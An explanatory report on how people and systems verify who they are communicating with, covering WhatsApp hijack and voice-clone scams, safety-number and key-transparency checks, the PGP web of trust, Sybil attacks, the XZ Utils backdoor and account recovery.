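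In another case, criminals tampered with the victim's contact list. The Standard's *WhatsApp hijackers use fake daughter to swindle HK$200k, bank staff foil plot* describes how they broke into a parent's WhatsApp account, copied some of the daughter's old voice messages and deleted the conversation with her. They then created a new contact with her photograph and nickname and used it to ask for HK$200,000. The recordings were genuine, so even a perfect detector of artificial speech would not have flagged them. A bank employee suggested ringing the daughter, and the parent kept the money.

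#### The father's voice notes

In the best-known case of 2026, a son received WhatsApp voice messages that sounded like his father. Wen Wei Po's *騎劫WhatsApp帳戶騙案｜男子遭假父親呃千萬元存款* (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper report, relays the account that police posted on 29 July. The speaker said he urgently needed HK$1 million to transfer to a friend. The son thought both the voice and the manner of speaking were extremely like his father's, and he paid. The criminals then asked for another HK$2 million, again supposedly for the friend, and later for further payments into several bank accounts. They stopped replying when he told them his savings were gone. He had lost more than HK$10 million, and he learned of the fraud only when the police contacted him.

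According to the police statement on the Hong Kong WhatsApp scam, the criminals first hijacked the father's account and then sent the voice notes from it. The son therefore received the imitation of his father's voice from the account he had always used to talk to him, not from an unknown number. News coverage concentrated on the voice. TechRadar's *WhatsApp scam costs Hong Kong man $1.27 million* presents the case as a warning about realistic AI and recommends a secret code word.

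The police were less definite about AI. Their July post warned generally that criminals in such cases may use it to forge the voices of people close to the victim, but did not say that these recordings were made that way. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1648* (2026) accordingly calls the voice "purported" AI, while The Standard's August report on the police figures calls it a deepfake. A clone is the most likely explanation, because old recordings are unlikely to have mentioned the right sums and a human mimic would have needed unusual skill. The hijacked account may also have contained recordings of the father that could be copied.

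It is impossible to tell how much the imitated voice added. Criminals also obtained money through the husband's and landlord's accounts, with no reported voice imitation, but the sums were much smaller. A written request for HK$1 million might have made the son hesitate. The father's account and voice seemed to confirm each other, but the criminals controlled both. Police advised people to phone the person before making any transfer. The son would have needed to call his father's ordinary telephone number, because a WhatsApp call might have reached the criminals.

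## Can people compare keys, or must software do it for them?

Signal and WhatsApp accept whatever key the company's server supplies. Someone who controls the server can therefore send the mother a false key for her daughter and intercept their messages without tampering with either phone or imitating either voice.

### How an interceptor swaps keys

1. The mother's app asks for her daughter's key, and the server sends the interceptor's key.
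2. The daughter's app asks for her mother's key and also receives one that belongs to the interceptor.
3. The mother asks which bank account she should pay. Her app encrypts the question with the interceptor's key, so the interceptor can read it.
4. The interceptor encrypts the question again with the daughter's real key and sends it on.
5. The daughter replies with her account number. The interceptor replaces it with another and passes the reply to the mother.

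Both women see an ordinary conversation, and most of it is genuine. They can expose the swap by comparing safety numbers, the 60 digits that each phone computes from its owner's key and the key it holds for the other person. The digits match when both phones hold the same two keys. They differ when there is an interceptor, because each phone then combines its owner's real key with a false one. The women can read the digits out or, if they are together, scan a QR code and let the app compare them. They should not send the digits through the chat they are checking, because the interceptor can change them.

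This attack is much harder than tricking someone into giving up a verification code. In Signal's announcement *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, Yen (2026) calls it very advanced and unlikely. It would take an outsider who could get past the security of major cloud providers, or a privileged insider targeting a specific account. But it has probably happened on a smaller service. In 2018 Dutch police decrypted 258,000 messages from the messenger IronChat, and a Dutch news network's investigation indicated that the police had most likely replaced the users' keys.

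### Few people start the check

For *Is that you, Alice?* (2017), Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues recruited 36 pairs of people who already knew each other. Each pair used WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger in turn to send a credit card number. The researchers asked participants to make sure that they were talking to their partner and that nobody else could read the messages.

Twelve pairs received only general information about threats, and just two found and completed the key comparison. The others made video calls, asked questions that only their friend could answer, or improvised in some other way. These methods can expose a stranger who has taken over an account, but not an interceptor who passes everything along, because the real friend is answering.

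The other 24 pairs first read slides explaining that the app used a key and that both people needed to see the same one. Their success rate averaged 79% across the three apps, compared with 14% for the pairs without the slides. Viber, which starts a phone call for the comparison and displays the digits during the call, did best at 96%. So most people could do the check once they knew it existed, but it was slow, taking an average of 3.2 minutes to find and another 7.8 to finish.

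The same group then tried building the prompt into the app. Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal*, tested a redesigned Signal on 30 pairs, who had no training and only a small bonus for behaving securely. About 90% completed the check with the new design, compared with 30% using the original, though many still did not know what the check was for.

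### Misunderstanding what the check shows

People who do not know what a check is for can complete every step and still trust an impostor. *When Signal hits the fan* describes a simulated attack on 28 computer science students. Their messages stopped going through, and Signal reported that their contact, Bob, had a new key. The researchers asked them to verify Bob and said they could call him into the room.

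Only seven participants compared the keys correctly. Thirteen others believed they had verified Bob when they had not. Six of them thought accepting his new key was the verification, and four had met him or asked him questions. Of the seven who compared correctly, only three suspected an attack. One participant reacted to the failure message with "Well great, and now what?" At the time, the screen showed two long keys with no instructions. Signal has since replaced them with a single safety number, which may have removed some of the confusion.

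A more recent experiment gave participants a stronger reason to be careful. *Can Johnny be a whistleblower?* (Häring, Grohs and colleagues, 2024) asked 18 people to play whistleblowers under an authoritarian government. They had to send secret documents over Signal to any of three journalists, if they could do so safely. Each journalist had a trustworthy business card, which gave a safety number, a QR code or the names of online accounts. Participants earned €15, plus a bonus of up to €9 that one wrong decision would lose them. Every "journalist" on Signal was an impostor, so the right decision was to send nothing.

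Seven of the 18 sent the documents to at least one impostor. Four of them had seen a check fail and asked the contact for help. The impostor then sent the safety number of the current chat, which matched the one on the participant's screen. These participants were comparing the impostor's number with itself, although they had the genuine number on a card. One impostor explained the original mismatch by saying that he had reinstalled Signal, which is the usual harmless cause.

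The other three failed for different reasons. One unknowingly pressed a button that marked the contact as verified, one gambled on winning the bonus, and one was under emotional stress. Eleven of the 18 had never used Signal, so experienced users might do better. But real whistleblowers would not have a researcher handing them reliable business cards, and they would find an impostor's excuse about a new phone more believable if most of their other contacts were genuine.

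### Missing a mismatch

Someone who starts the check and understands it must still notice if the two codes differ. Shirvanian, Saxena and George (2017), in *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications*, tested this with 25 students, most of whom rated their computer skills as good or excellent. The researchers explained the risk and gave the students no other task. An examiner either sat beside each participant or sent the code from another room.

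| How participants compared the code | Wrong codes accepted | Correct codes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Digits sent by text or email | 40% | 23% |
| Image sent by text | 13% | 19% |
| Digits spoken over a call | 26% | 0% |
| Digits on two phones side by side | 3% | 0% |
| Images on two phones side by side | 3% | 0% |
| QR code scanned by the app | 1% | 0% |

Participants did badly at a distance because they had to switch between two apps on one phone and remember what they had just seen. The 1% for QR codes came from one person who reported a match after the app had shown there was none.

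The 40% figure combines three kinds of wrong code. Participants accepted about 60% of the codes with a single wrong digit and about 50% of those with one wrong block, which implies that they accepted about 10% of the completely different codes. A simple key swap produces completely different codes. An interceptor who wants a near match must search through huge numbers of keys or tamper with the text message that carries the code. An interceptor who can rewrite the whole text message can make the codes match exactly, so even a perfect comparison would not detect the swap.

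Longer codes make the interceptor's search harder, but they are also harder for users to compare. In *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023), researchers at the University of York showed 162 people pairs of numbers side by side on a screen. Some pairs differed in only one five-digit block. Participants accepted these near matches 13.2% of the time when the numbers had 20 digits, 30.9% with 40 digits and 43.5% with 60, the length that Signal and WhatsApp use. Nearly a third of the 60-digit group accepted all four near matches they saw.

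The researchers concluded that 60-digit codes are considerably less secure than people assume, but the near matches that people missed most often are ones that an interceptor is very unlikely to be able to make. By the researchers' own estimates, finding a key that produces such a near match would take about 2^95 calculations, which would take a machine doing a trillion a second more than a billion years. For a 20-digit code, the same machine would need only an instant.

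The study provides less evidence about completely different numbers, because the researchers used these to test attention and excluded the 22 people (12% of those who finished) who got any wrong. Some were probably clicking through to collect the $2 payment, but a bored user of a messaging app may behave the same way.

### Codes read aloud over a call

People can compare a much shorter code if the app creates new keys for every call. Apps that do this, such as Phil Zimmermann's Zfone, are called crypto phones. They typically show each caller two words. The callers read their words to each other and hang up if they differ. An interceptor who swaps the keys has a one in 65,536 chance that both phones will show the same words.

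However, an interceptor who has swapped the keys also relays the call's audio. Suppose the mother's screen shows the code "tiger envelope" and the daughter's shows "harbour velvet". When the daughter reads out her code, the interceptor can block her words and play "tiger envelope" in an imitation of her voice. The code therefore protects the mother only if she can tell the imitation from her daughter's real voice.

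Shirvanian and Saxena (2014), in *Wiretapping via Mimicry*, tested this with the software of the time. They made false codes either by rearranging words or digits the victim had already spoken, or by converting an attacker's voice into the victim's using 50 recorded sentences (less than three minutes of speech). Thirty listeners heard three sentences from a speaker and then judged whether the same person was reading a code.

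Participants accepted 51% of the converted voices and 78% of the rearranged recordings, but only about 18% of the codes read by a different person. When the background noise had changed, they accepted 55% of genuine codes, only slightly more than the share of converted voices they accepted. Adding video might not have helped, since only two participants noticed that the lips did not match when the researchers replaced a spoken code in a video.

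The voices were new to the listeners, most of whom were not native English speakers. A 2015 post on a cryptography mailing list, *Pour one out for "voice authentication"*, raised the first objection and described the research as a bit short of a working attack. It also pointed out that the voice of someone reading a code is easy to imitate, because people read codes at an even pace and without emotion.

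Shirvanian and Saxena (2015), in *On the Security and Usability of Crypto Phones*, repeated the test over internet calls with 128 online participants. Half compared two-word codes and half compared four-word codes. With two words, participants accepted 44% of converted voices and 40% of entirely different voices. They also accepted about 30% of codes in which the right speaker said one wrong word. An interceptor's guess should be 65,536 times less likely to match a four-word code than a two-word code. But participants accepted 52% of four-word codes with one wrong word and 32% of those with every word wrong.

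These experiments are mainly of historical interest, because voice cloning now needs much less speech and produces better imitations. Hearing two words in a familiar voice is no longer good evidence that nobody is intercepting the call. The attack is still harder than an ordinary scam call, since the interceptor has to replace the words in both directions without an obvious gap. The mother and daughter could make it harder by chatting about the words as well as reading them out, though neither experiment tested this. Comparing the codes in person avoids this attack.

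### Handing the comparison to software

Software can compare the codes, which people do badly. A project at Texas A&M transcribes the spoken code and compares it automatically, and Alatawi and Saxena do the same for Signal safety numbers sent by text or read over a call. This should reduce missed mismatches. But a person still has to start the check, and the software would transcribe a cloned voice just as it would a real one.

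Another approach, social authentication, uses accounts that people already recognise. The daughter's app publishes her key through her social media accounts, and the mother's app compares it with the key from Signal. The mother only has to confirm that the accounts are her daughter's. In *I Don’t Even Have to Bother Them!*, Vaziripour, Howard and colleagues (2019) tried this with 42 people in a laboratory and surveyed another 421. The laboratory participants liked that it was fast and that they could check a contact without interrupting that person. But they distrusted social media companies and did not see how a public account could make a conversation more private.

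Häring and colleagues included a version of this method in their whistleblower experiment. In a pilot with nine students, three accepted an impostor because of it, some by overlooking a slightly misspelt account name. The researchers then had the app compare the names whenever the user had typed in the expected one. After this and other changes, only one of the 18 participants in the main study failed because of the method.

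### How key transparency works

Signal launched automatic key verification in August 2026. It uses key transparency, a public, audited log that lets users check that everyone sees the same key for an account. To show the mother a false key, an interceptor must either show it to everyone, including the daughter, or keep two versions of the log without anyone noticing.

The log works like a ledger that Signal can only add to. Signal adds an entry whenever someone registers, changes their phone number or username, or re-creates their account. It scrambles the entries so that auditors cannot read phone numbers or usernames.

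Reading a billion entries to find the daughter's would be impractical, so each entry comes with an index of everyone listed up to that point. Suppose the log has eight entries and hers is the third.

1. The search begins with the index at entry 4. She is in it, so her entry is one of the first four.
2. She is not in the index at entry 2, so hers must be entry 3 or 4.
3. She is in the index at entry 3, so hers is entry 3.

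Each lookup halves the remaining entries, so a log of a billion entries needs at most 30 lookups, the maximum Yen gives, because 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. The real system's indexes store more than names because people can change their keys several times.

Signal's server searches and returns the records it used, so the app can check the result. The daughter's app looks up the daughter in the same way, so it checks the same entries as her mother's app and can spot a false one.

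A dishonest server could still keep two logs and show one to each woman. To prevent this, outside auditors check that each new version of the log preserves everything in the previous one, and they sign only one version at each point. The auditors are Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and Trail of Bits, a security firm that wrote its own auditing software and says nobody pays it to do the audits. The app also requires a signature from an auditor that Signal runs. All three signatures must cover a version from the past seven days, so a server could maintain two logs for a week at most before apps began to show warnings.

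The auditors can't tell whether a new key really belongs to the daughter, so the two women's apps have to monitor the log. The daughter's app regularly checks that the entry for her account is correct. Her mother's app must also look her up more than once. Otherwise, an interceptor could add a false key, wait for the mother to use it, and then restore the real one. If a later lookup showed that the key had changed, the mother would have to ask her daughter about it through another channel, because a new phone also changes the key. Key transparency therefore detects interception but does not prevent it, and the interceptor may have read several days of messages before either woman notices.

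### What the green tick leaves open

The mother opens her daughter's safety number screen and taps "Verify automatically". If the check succeeds, she sees a green tick and "Encryption verified". This takes far less effort than comparing 60 digits and doesn't rely on her to spot a mismatch, but she still has to start it, because Signal's app automatically checks only its owner's entry in the log. If the mother never taps the button, a dishonest server could list the daughter's real key in the log and send the mother a different one.

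The check also requires the contact's phone number. According to Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?*, it may not work if the chat began with a username or the contact has since changed their number. This excludes some of the people who most need it, such as a source who gives a journalist only a username to keep their number private. The two have to compare safety numbers by hand.

A failed check is hard to interpret. According to Trail of Bits, an app reports that the feature is "currently unavailable" when it finds an unexpected key under its owner's account. The feature can also be unavailable because the phone's clock is wrong. Signal tells users that a missing or changed status does not mean that someone has compromised the chat. That will nearly always be true, but it gives people a reason to ignore the rare warning of a real compromise.

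A successful check shows only that everyone sees the same key for an account, not who controls the account. A stranger who registers a new number and poses as a cabinet minister can get a green tick. So can a criminal who takes over the daughter's account and registers it on another phone, because the log records the criminal's key as the account's new key. In the whistleblower experiment, key transparency could eventually have exposed a hacked Signal server, but not someone who had obtained a journalist's number through a SIM swap.

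### WhatsApp, Apple and Google

WhatsApp also has a public directory of keys, and its owner, Meta, says the app checks it automatically. Lawlor and Lewi point out in *WhatsApp Key Transparency* that WhatsApp's equivalent of a safety number changes whenever either person adds a device, which makes manual comparison hard to keep up. In a group of twenty, people would have to make 190 comparisons to check every pair, and repeat some of them whenever anyone added a device. Cloudflare audits WhatsApp's log too, and according to slides by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, it sees no names, phone numbers or public keys.

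Apple added Contact Key Verification to iPhones with iOS 17.2. According to Android Authority, users can tap a warning to see a number, then compare it with their contact in person or by voice. Comparing by voice has the same weakness as the crypto phones.

Google relies more on people meeting. Its Key Verifier, available on Android 10 and later, lets users scan a contact's QR code in Google Messages. *Android System Key Verifier*, Google's guide for app developers, describes a store of contacts' keys on the phone that other apps can also use, so two people could meet once to verify their keys for several apps. There seem to be no public figures on how many people have used this check or those of the other companies.

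The two people must scan each other's codes, but Google lets them scan a screenshot instead. This helps a mother and daughter who live far apart, provided the screenshot arrives through a channel the interceptor does not control. If the daughter's "new" account sends it in the same chat her mother is trying to check, the mother will repeat the whistleblowers' mistake and confirm the impostor's key.

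## Can acquaintances vouch for someone you do not know?

Two people can scan each other's keys only if they can meet or already share a channel they trust. If two strangers can't meet, a mutual acquaintance can sometimes confirm that a key belongs to the person named on it. PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an email encryption program from the early 1990s, lets users certify each other's keys, so that someone can accept a stranger's key through a chain of acquaintances. Users call this network the web of trust.

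### What signing a key asserts

Anyone can create a PGP key in any name. Nobody checks the name and email address on it, even when the owner uploads it to a key server, a public directory of keys. To make a key more credible, another user checks who the owner is and signs the key with their own private key. *Dead Letters to Alice* (Leiding and Dähn, 2016) explains that people broadly take this signature to confirm that the name and address on the key match its owner's.

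Signing someone's key helps confirm who uses it but does not recommend that person. In 2011 intruders broke into kernel.org (k.org), the site that distributes the core of the Linux operating system, and its developers argued about using signed keys to decide who could return. tglx (2011), one of the developers, wrote that if Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, signed Adrian's key, others could be fairly sure that its user was Adrian, but that the signature was not "a free ticket for a k.org account".

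Alice therefore has to make two separate judgements about Bob, which the Linux Foundation's *PGP Web of Trust* calls validity and trust. Validity is how certain she can be that a key belongs to Bob. Trust is how far she relies on him to check other people's keys. If Bob is her brother and read her his key's fingerprint over dinner, she can be sure the key is his. But if she knows he signs keys without checking who owns them, she should ignore his signatures on strangers' keys.

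### A worked example

GnuPG, a free program compatible with PGP, decides whether a key is valid based on how much the user trusts the people who signed it. By default, it accepts a key signed by one fully trusted person or three marginally trusted people, as long as the signers' own keys are valid and the chain of signed keys is at most five keys long. One of GnuPG's test scripts contains a small example.

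1. Alice has signed Bobby's key herself, so it is valid.
2. Bobby has signed the keys of Carol, David and Frank. Alice has not said whether she trusts Bobby's checking, so GnuPG does not accept these keys.
3. Alice gives Bobby full trust. His signature alone now makes all three keys valid.
4. Carol, David and Frank have all signed Grace's key. Alice has set no trust in them, so Grace's key is still in doubt.
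5. Alice gives Carol and David marginal trust, which is one signer too few.
6. She gives Frank marginal trust as well, and Grace's key becomes valid.

Alice has now accepted the key of a woman she has never met. Three people signed it, but Alice accepted all three of their keys because Bobby vouched for them, so one mistake by Bobby could invalidate every decision that relies on those keys.

The default rule also assumes that the three signers checked independently. If they all glanced at the same passport and each expected the others to raise any problem, their three signatures may protect Alice little better than one.

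Users can also delegate trust, so Alice accepts Bobby's choice of introducers as well as his signatures. This saves her from rating everyone herself, but the Linux Foundation warns that an attacker could then infiltrate an organisation by stealing only the key at the top.

### How far the network grew

*PGP Web of Trust Statistics* reports that in January 1996 only about a third of PGP keys had a signature from any other key. The largest group in which every key was linked to every other by a chain of signatures had 3,100 keys. Guardiola's *Macro- and micro-structure of trust networks* reports 191,548 people and 286,290 signatures in the whole web of trust as of July 2001.

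Ulrich, Holz and colleagues downloaded the key servers' entire contents as of December 2009 for *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (2011), the most thorough survey.

| Keys in December 2009 | Number |
|---|---|
| All keys on the servers | 2,725,504 |
| Valid keys that had given or received a signature | 325,410 |
| Keys in the largest mutually reachable group | about 45,000 |

Fewer than one key in 60 belonged to the group whose members could all, in principle, check each other. Even within that group, GnuPG's limit on the length of chains meant that the best-connected key could reach only about 40,100 others, leaving nearly 5,000 out of range. About a third of the group had signed fewer than three keys, so they often depended on a single chain of fully trusted people and could not use the rule about three marginal signers. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers could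 see signatures but not how far anyone trusted the signers.

Many of the listed owners had also become unreachable. In 2015 Leiding and Dähn tested the email addresses on the servers without sending any mail. Of the 2.2 million addresses they could test individually, 40.5% no longer existed. A key with a dead address can still be used to check old signatures, but the address is little help to someone trying to contact the owner.

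### Why it declined

The web of trust required a lot of work from its users, who had to meet people, compare fingerprints, sign and upload keys, and then rate how carefully each acquaintance checked others. In *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide*, a manual for highly technical readers, Ryabitsev concedes that "very few people understand how the Web of Trust works". The guide recommends combining the web with trust on first use, which requires no acquaintances.

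Signatures also expose who knows whom. A chain is useful to strangers only if they can see it, and people often have good reasons to keep a relationship private, as LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* points out. The old key servers recorded when people signed each other's keys and never deleted anything. A journalist who signed a source's key and uploaded it would have published a dated record that they knew each other.

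#### Two hours of passports

Many signatures came from key-signing parties, where people at a conference checked each other's identity documents. *What defines an identity?* (2014), a blog post by a member of the volunteer Linux project Debian, describes a 2005 party in Finland where more than 200 people stood in a folded line, passports in hand, to check everyone else. The author recalls that after two hours nobody was checking anything, and everyone counted on somebody else to raise the alarm.

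The next year, in Mexico, a developer named Martin Krafft tested the ritual. He showed an identity card from the "Transnational Republic", which is not a country, and dozens of people agreed to sign his key. The experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Krafft was who he claimed to be and many of the signers had known him for years. But the signers who did not know him had relied on a document that no government had issued. In 2016, someone presented a fake passport at a signing event at FOSDEM, a free software conference in Belgium. Tilanus (2016), who describes the event in *Fake passport at FOSDEM 2016 keysigning?*, had seen only the fake document and could no longer confirm who its holder was.

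Debian changed its key-signing parties after Krafft's test. Participants now confirm together that they all hold the same printed list of keys, then meet in their own time and talk. *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust* (Wolf and Quiroga, 2018) reports that people exchange far fewer signatures this way but that each one means more. At the 2007 conference, the average participant's key was directly connected to 14.55% of the others at the start and to 21.45% some weeks later. The blog post's author goes further and refuses to sign for anyone they have not talked to long enough to recognise, whatever passport that person shows.

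#### The flood of 2019

The key servers let anyone attach a signature to anyone else's key, which is how acquaintances were supposed to vouch for each other. In June 2019 somebody used this to flood the keys of two well-known PGP developers with bogus signatures. *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, by one of the two, reports about 55,000 of them on the author's key, which had grown to 17 megabytes. The other developer's key was more than twice as bad.

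The signatures made the keys unusable, although they fooled nobody about who owned them. GnuPG usually failed to import the flooded key from the servers, so people could not learn whether its owner had cancelled it. On a computer that had the key, checking one signed piece of software took 145 seconds of processor time, when it would normally take less than one.

Neal (2019), a developer of the rival program Sequoia PGP, wrote that nobody could prevent flooding attacks without redesigning the servers. A new key server had just opened that resisted flooding by refusing to distribute anyone's signatures on other people's keys. As a result, users could not find acquaintances' endorsements there, which had been the point of the web of trust.

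### Where people still use it

During an argument about GnuPG's security in December 2025, Peter Gutmann asked whether anything still used the "cobweb of trust". One reply named Debian, and Funk (2025), in *Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG*, added the Linux kernel.

Both projects have good reason to persist. Without supervision, a Debian developer can upload software that will run on millions of computers. The members live all over the world and have no employer to issue them badges. At the end of 2016, the project's active key collections held about 1,500 keys, compared with more than four million on the public servers. Maintainers decided which keys belonged in the project's collections, an arrangement Wolf and Quiroga call a curated web of trust.

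Keeping a set of trusted keys up to date takes work, as Debian found when it replaced keys that had become too short to be safe. In January 2015, 252 developers, about a quarter of the project, lost full access because they had not switched by the deadline. Two and a half years later, 167 of them had still done nothing. Wolf and Quiroga think that most had already drifted away, in which case Debian removed keys that a thief could have used without the owners noticing.

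According to *Kernel developer PGP keyring*, a new key can join the kernel's collection only if at least one person already in it has signed the key, so that maintainers can trace every key back to Torvalds. LF Decentralized Trust, a branch of the Linux Foundation, says two signatures are required and considers the system too laborious for the foundation's hundreds of other projects. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026), presented at a conference in October, proposes replacing the kernel's web of signatures with a more private one.

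Other defenders of the web of trust want to keep it but hide its technical workings from users. *Branching Out* (Neal, 2023) describes a tool that presents the web of trust as something like an address book. Sequoia PGP (2020) supported software that lets a group of activists, lawyers or journalists appoint its own certifier, so that ordinary members do not have to judge how well the others check identities.

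These uses have a small membership and somebody in charge, which answers an objection that Frank Eigler raised in *kernel.org status* (2011). Eigler argued that someone looking at a stranger's signature has no proof of how carefully the stranger checked, so the reliable part of the web is "only one hop deep". Another developer replied that GnuPG lets users mark careless signers as untrusted. That works if users know which signers are careless, as members of a project may but strangers on a key server will not.

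### One attacker, many names

Several acquaintances who vouch for each other online may all be fake identities controlled by one person, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed how hard this is to prevent when no central authority issues identities.

If an online club admits anyone whom three members vouch for, an attacker might get in under three names by charming different members each time. The three false members can then vouch for a fourth, and any three of those four can vouch for a fifth. The attacker can keep adding false members without further help from the real ones. Douceur proved more generally that if newcomers need *q* vouchers, *q* dishonest participants can create as many identities as they like.

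Requiring more vouchers does not remove the problem. Suppose the club requires three vouchers and has 300 honest members who vet newcomers at different times. The attacker can approach them in groups of three, under a different name each time, and collect 300 ÷ 3 = 100 identities without needing one false member to vouch for another. If the club required ten vouchers, the attacker could still collect 30.

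The members could require each applicant to complete a task that takes substantial resources, such as solving a computing puzzle. But an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 50 people, and if the tests happen one after another, a single computer can take them all. Douceur concluded that this defence works only under conditions that are unrealistic in a large system, which include nearly equal resources and testing everyone at once.

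A forger still cannot easily fool a GnuPG user. Ulrich and colleagues point out that Alice's program ignores a thousand false signers until she marks them as trusted, and she has no reason to do that for strangers. The danger is greater in systems that count vouchers automatically. That danger also helps explain why the webs that survive have a central figure such as Torvalds or a team of maintainers.

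### Counting friendships instead of names

An attacker can invent names without effort, but befriending a real person takes work. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) bases a defence on this difference. It represents each identity as a point and each relationship of real trust as a line between two points. However many false identities the attacker creates, they connect to the honest users only through the few people the attacker has persuaded to trust them. The paper calls these connections attack edges.

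SybilGuard finds the bottleneck without anyone needing a map of the whole network.

1. Each user's software randomly pairs up that user's friends and keeps the pairing fixed. A route that arrives from one friend always leaves through the friend paired with them.
2. Every user sends out a route that passes from friend to friend for a set number of steps, about 2,000 in a network of a million people.
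3. A user accepts a stranger only if their two routes cross.

Honest users' routes usually cross, because the routes are long and real social networks are well connected. Routes from the false identities must pass through an attack edge. The fixed pairings keep two routes together once they follow the same line in the same direction, so all the routes through one attack edge take the same path and differ only in how many steps they have left. SybilGuard accepts one identity for each possible number of steps, or about 2,000 for each person deceived.

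That was still a lot. *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, cut it sharply by using many short routes instead of one long one.

| In a network of a million honest users | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| False identities accepted per deceived friendship | about 2,000 | about 10 |
| Deceived friendships needed to outnumber the honest users | about 500 | about 100,000 |

The researchers also proved that no method based on how well a social network is connected could do much better. But the guarantee doesn't cover every user, only most, and someone with a false friend nearby in the network gets less protection. It also limits only the total number of false identities. An impostor who wants to deceive one particular person may need just one false identity and one mutual friend.

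### When software makes the friends

SybilGuard was designed for strong relationships, such as those between colleagues or relatives, rather than friendships in an online chat room. Online social networks blur this distinction, and false accounts on them have averaged about 150 links each to other users. A limit of ten identities per friendship does not stop an attacker who can give every identity 150 friends.

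Language models make it much cheaper to build the kind of friendship that exists only in messages. If winning someone's confidence took ten hours of conversation, the 100,000 friendships in the table would take a million hours, or a year's work for about 500 people. Software can hold the conversations at the same time, and if each friendship cost $5 in computing, all of them would cost $500,000. SybilLimit's mathematics would still be correct, but the friendships it counts would have become cheap to build.

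The best evidence that software can win people's trust comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance scams. Participants exchanged messages for a week with either a human or a language model. They trusted the model more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human partners. The study did not measure whether people would vouch for such a friend. Vouching is a bigger favour in some ways, but introducing two people takes little effort, and the person who does it may not think of it as a security decision.

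The FBI reported that impostors posing as senior American officials have asked their targets for introductions to other people. If the next target calls the friend who made the introduction, the friend will confirm it. To find the fraud, the target has to ask how the friend knows the supposed official and whether they have ever met.

Requiring acquaintances to have met in person would restore much of the difficulty of getting a fake identity vouched for, because software cannot attend a meeting. It would also exclude many real friendships, such as those between people who have worked together online for years.

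### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a compression program included in most versions of Linux, and for years one volunteer did most of the work on it. In 2021 a developer using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. The following year, several accounts with little other history complained about the project's slow pace and pressed the volunteer to share control. Many people who have studied the messages suspect that the same attacker was behind Jia Tan and the complaining accounts, which would make this a small Sybil attack on the volunteer.

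Jia Tan took two years to become a maintainer, according to LF Decentralized Trust, which thinks a state was most likely behind the name. Early in 2024 Jia Tan added hidden code that would have let the attacker run commands on other people's computers through SSH, and the code reached released versions of the program. An engineer found it while investigating an odd slowdown. Affinidi's *The Linux Kernel Trusts Your Code. Should It Trust You?* stresses that no identity verification system played any part in the discovery. Affinidi is developing such a system, so it has an interest in making this point, but its account of the discovery is right.

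The attacker worked entirely in text, without cloning a voice or impersonating an existing person. The trust was partly deserved, since much of Jia Tan's work was good. A check that the messages came from the usual Jia Tan would have passed every time. The campaign began before capable chat software was widely available, so it probably took years of somebody's working life. An attacker who used a language model to write the friendly emails and routine fixes could try the same thing on many projects at once.

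Key signing might have helped a little. If the project had required Jia Tan to meet another developer, the attacker would have needed to send someone, and that person's face and passport would have given investigators more to follow. But a state can supply both, and as tglx had argued about Adrian, a signature on a key doesn't show what the key's owner intends to do.

### Vouching with limits

Some institutions use acquaintances more narrowly. They decide in advance who may vouch, for whom and for what purpose, and they rely on the acquaintance's word only for that purpose.

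Acquaintances can vouch for someone who needs to recover an account. In *It's not what you know, but who you know* (2009), Schechter, Egelman and Reeder tested a system at Microsoft in which people named several friends as trustees. Someone who later lost their password had to contact the trustees and collect a recovery code from each. Of the 19 participants who called their trustees, 17 got back in. By comparison, only about 60% of Google's American users could recall the answers to their security questions, but the Microsoft figure excludes participants who never called. The researchers also found that people need reminding of whom they chose.

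The same experiment tested whether attackers could deceive the trustees. Emails from someone posing as the account's owner mostly failed. Telephone calls from people close to the owner, who could make the request personal, worked well enough that the researchers called for stronger protection. They ran these tests years before voice cloning was cheap, so an attacker today would not need to be close to the owner to sound convincing.

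Facebook introduced a similar feature in 2011. Users picked three to five friends, and anyone locked out needed codes from three of them to get back in. A criminal who had taken over three of the friends' accounts could collect the codes and take over a fourth, whose owner might be one of the friends someone else had picked. Facebook has since withdrawn the feature.

Google brought the idea back in October 2025 with recovery contacts, which let an account owner name up to ten people. An owner who is locked out sees a number on screen and tells it to a contact, who confirms it on their own device. The number ties the contact's approval to one recovery attempt, but an impostor who starts the attempt also gets its number. The mother from the earlier examples could receive a call in her daughter's voice asking her to approve "47". She should hang up and ring her daughter before approving it,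 as she would if the voice had asked for money.

Governments have also long relied on acquaintances to confirm identity. Some applicants for a British passport need a countersignature from someone who has known them for at least two years, is not a relative or partner, and does not live with them. The countersigner, who must belong to a recognised profession or be of good standing in the community, confirms that the photograph is a true likeness. They give their own passport details, so officials can contact them and they risk prosecution if they lie. There seem to be no public figures on how often countersigners vouch for impostors.

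The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 identity guidelines, which federal agencies follow when they enrol people in online services, include a related role called an "applicant reference". This person can vouch for the identity or circumstances of someone who lacks the usual documents, such as a person who has lost their home. The service must first check the reference's own identity at least as strictly as it would check the applicant's. This rule would prevent three invented people from vouching for a fourth, which was possible in the online club, but a real person with good documents could still be bribed or deceived.

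## How can an organisation check who is asking for a payment or a password reset?

An organisation can write down its checks and require every employee to follow them, which few families do. But its employees also handle requests from people they have never met, and one mistake can cost millions. An impostor can exploit two ordinary requests by posing as a supplier that has changed banks and emails a new account for future payments, or as an employee who rings the IT help desk because a work password has stopped working.

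Payment and password reset requests are both requests for recovery, in which someone asks the organisation to replace a trust anchor it already holds, such as a supplier's account number or an employee's password. An impostor will give the same reason for the change as an honest person.

### A supplier's new bank account

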